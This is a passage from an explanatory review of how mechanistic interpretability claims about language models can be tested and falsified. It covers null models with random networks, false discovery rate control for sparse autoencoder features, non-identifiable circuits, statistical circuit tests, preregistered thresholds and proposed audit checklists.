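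| Probing with ablation | The concept occupies a small part of the activations, ablation removes all of it, and the change in behaviour is due to that concept |

Researchers have tested some of these assumptions. In 2025, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same model and found that about a third of the large SAE's latents had no equivalent in the smaller one. This counts against the assumption that SAEs recover a single, complete set of units.

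None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited contained a falsifiability test by their criteria, and three contained a partial one. Their coding is strict enough that Wang and colleagues' paper gets a "no", even though its completeness test could have exposed a faulty circuit and did expose large gaps. The audit is therefore better evidence that papers leave their assumptions unstated than that they avoid tests that could prove their claims wrong.

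### Three claims that need different tests

An explanation that stays the same when the model changes completely would refute the claim that the method behind it tracks the model. An edge detector fails this test by design because it does not use the model. The 2018 randomization tests appeared to show that Guided Backprop fails too, though its maps did change with the model on other tasks. Those results refute the claim that Guided Backprop always reflects what a network has learned, but not the claim that it sometimes does.

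To refute a particular explanation, a researcher needs to find an intervention or new inputs for which its prediction fails. Researchers have refuted several explanations this way. For example, the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M usually attended to something else. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an SAE refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to web text.

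Some explanations have passed a test they could have failed. Sheng and Fu compared the circuits for simple proofs, such as that of "p and q", with the circuits for compound proofs, such as that of "(p and q) or r". If the extra components in the compound circuit combine steps, removing them should harm compound proofs but not simple ones. When Sheng and Fu removed them from a sparse model trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy fell on compound proofs and largely held up on simple ones.

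Lee and colleagues rate the hypotheses of causal methods as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour. Unless researchers say in advance on which inputs the behaviour should change and by how much, they can easily dismiss a failed intervention as an exception.

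The claim that one method beats another can be refuted only on a measure that both sides accept, which practical tasks can supply. Smith and colleagues predicted that classifiers built from SAE latents would have an advantage on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but a plain linear probe clearly beat them. Faithfulness rankings are much harder to refute, because defenders of a losing method can blame the replacement value or the metric, and the reversals in published rankings make that a reasonable defence.

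### Chance findings and the dead salmon

Researchers who search a neural network for meaningful neurons can make the same mistake as the salmon analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number. If a researcher tests 1,000 neurons for a link with sentiment at the 5% level and none of them has one, about 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 neurons will still pass by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 here. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it can miss many real effects. A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings.

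Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the second approach to an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M. From 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar took the 512 most active on 4,096 film-review sentences and generated a random decoy for each. A decoy has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the sentiment labels. A single classifier then used all the latents and decoys, and each latent's score was

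W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its decoy|

A latent that adds nothing is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The procedure kept 129 latents at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so on average at most about 13 of them should be false discoveries.

Enkhbayar concluded that the other 75% were noise or spurious correlations. That goes too far, because a latent can also fail when another latent carries the same information or when its effect is too weak to detect in this sample. The guarantee also assumes that the latents are normally distributed, but SAE latents are never negative and are mostly zero. A latent that passes is associated with the labels, but the model may not use it.

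### Random networks as the comparison

Correcting for the number of tests does not remove every misleading result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a probe that predicted sentiment from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. The probe did better than guessing even on sentences it was not trained on. This need not be due to chance, because a random network's activations still carry information about the words in the input.

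The paper, which was on the ICML programme in 2026, therefore proposes replacing guessing with random computation as the null model. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The paper compared trained BERT with random networks on three probing tasks, using 20 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than in the usual comparison.

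The third task repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's test of whether a language model encodes where places are, using the much smaller Pythia-160m. This time the random networks kept the trained model's word embeddings. The trained model's final layers beat the random networks by about 25 standard deviations, but that number is large because the random networks hardly differed from one another, and the paper describes the improvement as slight. The claim that the model learns something about location beyond its word embeddings held up, but in a weaker form than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

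With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. Beating 19 gives 2/21, or 0.095. The negative result for sentiment may therefore partly reflect low statistical power, and the later layers did show a rising trend. No layer could pass after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which would require a p-value of 0.05/12 or less and therefore at least 239 random networks.

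*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls passing such a test "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so passing the test shows that training made a difference, but not that the proposed explanation is correct.

### Explanations that tie at a perfect score

Non-identifiability is a more serious obstacle, because it remains even when every measurement is exact. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough that every candidate circuit could be listed. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper looked for explanations in the form of logic gates, such as AND and OR.

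An invented neuron shows how one set of activations can support two readings.

| Inputs | Activation | Counts as 1 if above 0.5 | Counts as 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. Méloux and colleagues kept a reading if they could find consistent readings for the later neurons in the circuit.

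Eighty-five circuits in the network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had about 536 consistent readings on average. A search in the other direction started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly under interchange interventions, in 159 different ways altogether.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

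These counts are high partly because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count separately. They also tested each circuit by running it alone, and a completeness test like Wang and colleagues' might have eliminated some of the 85. But the two algorithms that both matched perfectly do conflict, because they imply that the network takes different steps.

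To resolve the conflict, researchers need a test for which the rival explanations predict different results, or an additional assumption that rules some of them out. A more precise version of the same score cannot help, because both explanations already have a perfect score, and neither can more data of the same kind. One possible assumption is that the smallest circuit is preferable, but in these experiments that still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Another option is to restrict the maps between activations and variables, since even random networks can pass when the maps are unrestricted.

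### The pragmatist reply

Pragmatists reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one, as long as it predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but predict the same motions, so physicists use whichever is convenient.

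*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. It says researchers should specify which questions the stand-in is meant to answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Which stand-in is best is then a factual question, although two may tie. Such an explanation is falsifiable because it fails if its answers are wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite, realist view. They argue that a network's internal computation provides a unique explanation of its behaviour, and that research should aim to match it step by step. If they are right, explanations tied in the XOR experiment because the tests are too weak, not because several are equally correct.

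The pragmatist reply works best when the rival explanations agree on every input that matters. Lee and colleagues describe a case where they might not. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine article "el", and one neuron causes the choice. Suppose all the doctors in the available data are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Both explanations predict the same outputs on these data, so a pragmatist could accept either. A user checking for bias needs to know which is right, and testing the model on sentences about female doctors or male nurses could settle it. A pragmatist can also test the explanation on such sentences, but only after someone has thought of them.

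### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned claims about circuits into three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
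- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that the researchers had added at random. The test applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

The tests covered two circuits built by hand and four that researchers had found in trained models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
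|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and about 20% of the edges of the name-completion circuit without making either less faithful, so neither was minimal. But both were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The tests therefore refuted the claim that these circuits are exact and minimal, but not the claim that they matter for the task.

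The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher or lower than the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 lower than the model on every sentence would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass. A circuit passes the equivalence test when there is no significant difference, and the independence test when there is no significant relationship. Either result can occur because there are too few data, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

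Their results also clearly illustrate Duhem's problem. For the name-completion and later-year tasks, replacing every activation in the model with those from an altered sentence did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This did not happen when the activations were replaced with zeros. A model whose activations all come from another sentence is equivalent to an intact model running on that sentence, so it may still give some valid answers. A surprising result in such a test may therefore be due to the ablation and not the circuit.

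### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

A researcher who sees the result before deciding what counts as success can choose a standard that the explanation meets. McCann tried to prevent this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026) by setting four thresholds in advance for an explanation of a small transformer that checks sequences of brackets. The transformer's outputs had to be extremely close to those of the exact bracket-checking algorithm, its weights had to match the explanation's, and the predicted effects of patching and of ablating each component had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.

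The network missed the threshold for its outputs, with a divergence 1.74 times the permitted maximum. It met the other three thresholds, but McCann points out that it could not have failed them. The explanation was originally going to be a program written by hand, but the final version was built from the trained network's own weights, so the weights matched automatically.

McCann planned to predict patching effects with attribution patching, the gradient approximation behind EAP. Across five networks, its predictions correlated with the measured effects at −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so it clearly failed the threshold. McCann replaced it with Integrated Gradients, which raised the correlation above 0.9995. But in this setting the sum that Integrated Gradients computes must equal the measured effect, apart from rounding, so the new test checks only the arithmetic. Attribution patching's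 failure here may not extend to circuit searches, since EAP did well on MIB's name-completion task in GPT-2.

The harder test applied the explanation to networks trained from different random starting points, after aligning their weights as closely as the architecture's symmetries allowed. The correlations for component effects were only 0.52 to 0.69, and the weights did not match. This refutes the claim that the explanation describes every network trained on the task, though the explanation may still describe the network it came from. The case also shows that a demanding test requires the researcher to fix the explanation and the method of prediction as well as the threshold, and to check that the explanation could fail.

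### Audit checklists

In June 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, proposed that researchers develop shared guidelines for checking one another's claims. Their draft pairs common faults with checks:

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Showing only favourable examples | Use random or complete samples, and report failures |
| No null model | Run the method on random networks or scrambled labels |
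| Correlation presented as causation | Ablate or patch the components |
| Explanation fits only familiar data | Test it on altered and held-out inputs |

Lan and colleagues' main example is a dispute about how small networks multiply the elements of a mathematical group. Two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations, and a third later found that both were partly right but not comparable because their methods differed. A null model would probably not have exposed this, since both explanations had captured something real. Comparing the two directly within one framework helped. Lan and colleagues therefore also want a public platform where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and where readers can trace the evidence and assumptions behind each claim.

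The proposal is too new to have a record of overturned claims, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. McCann's three automatic passes illustrate this risk. Lin and Liu make the narrower request that a paper making a causal claim list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false. This would make it harder to defend a claim after a failed test by blaming an unstated assumption, though it would not make an explanation unique.
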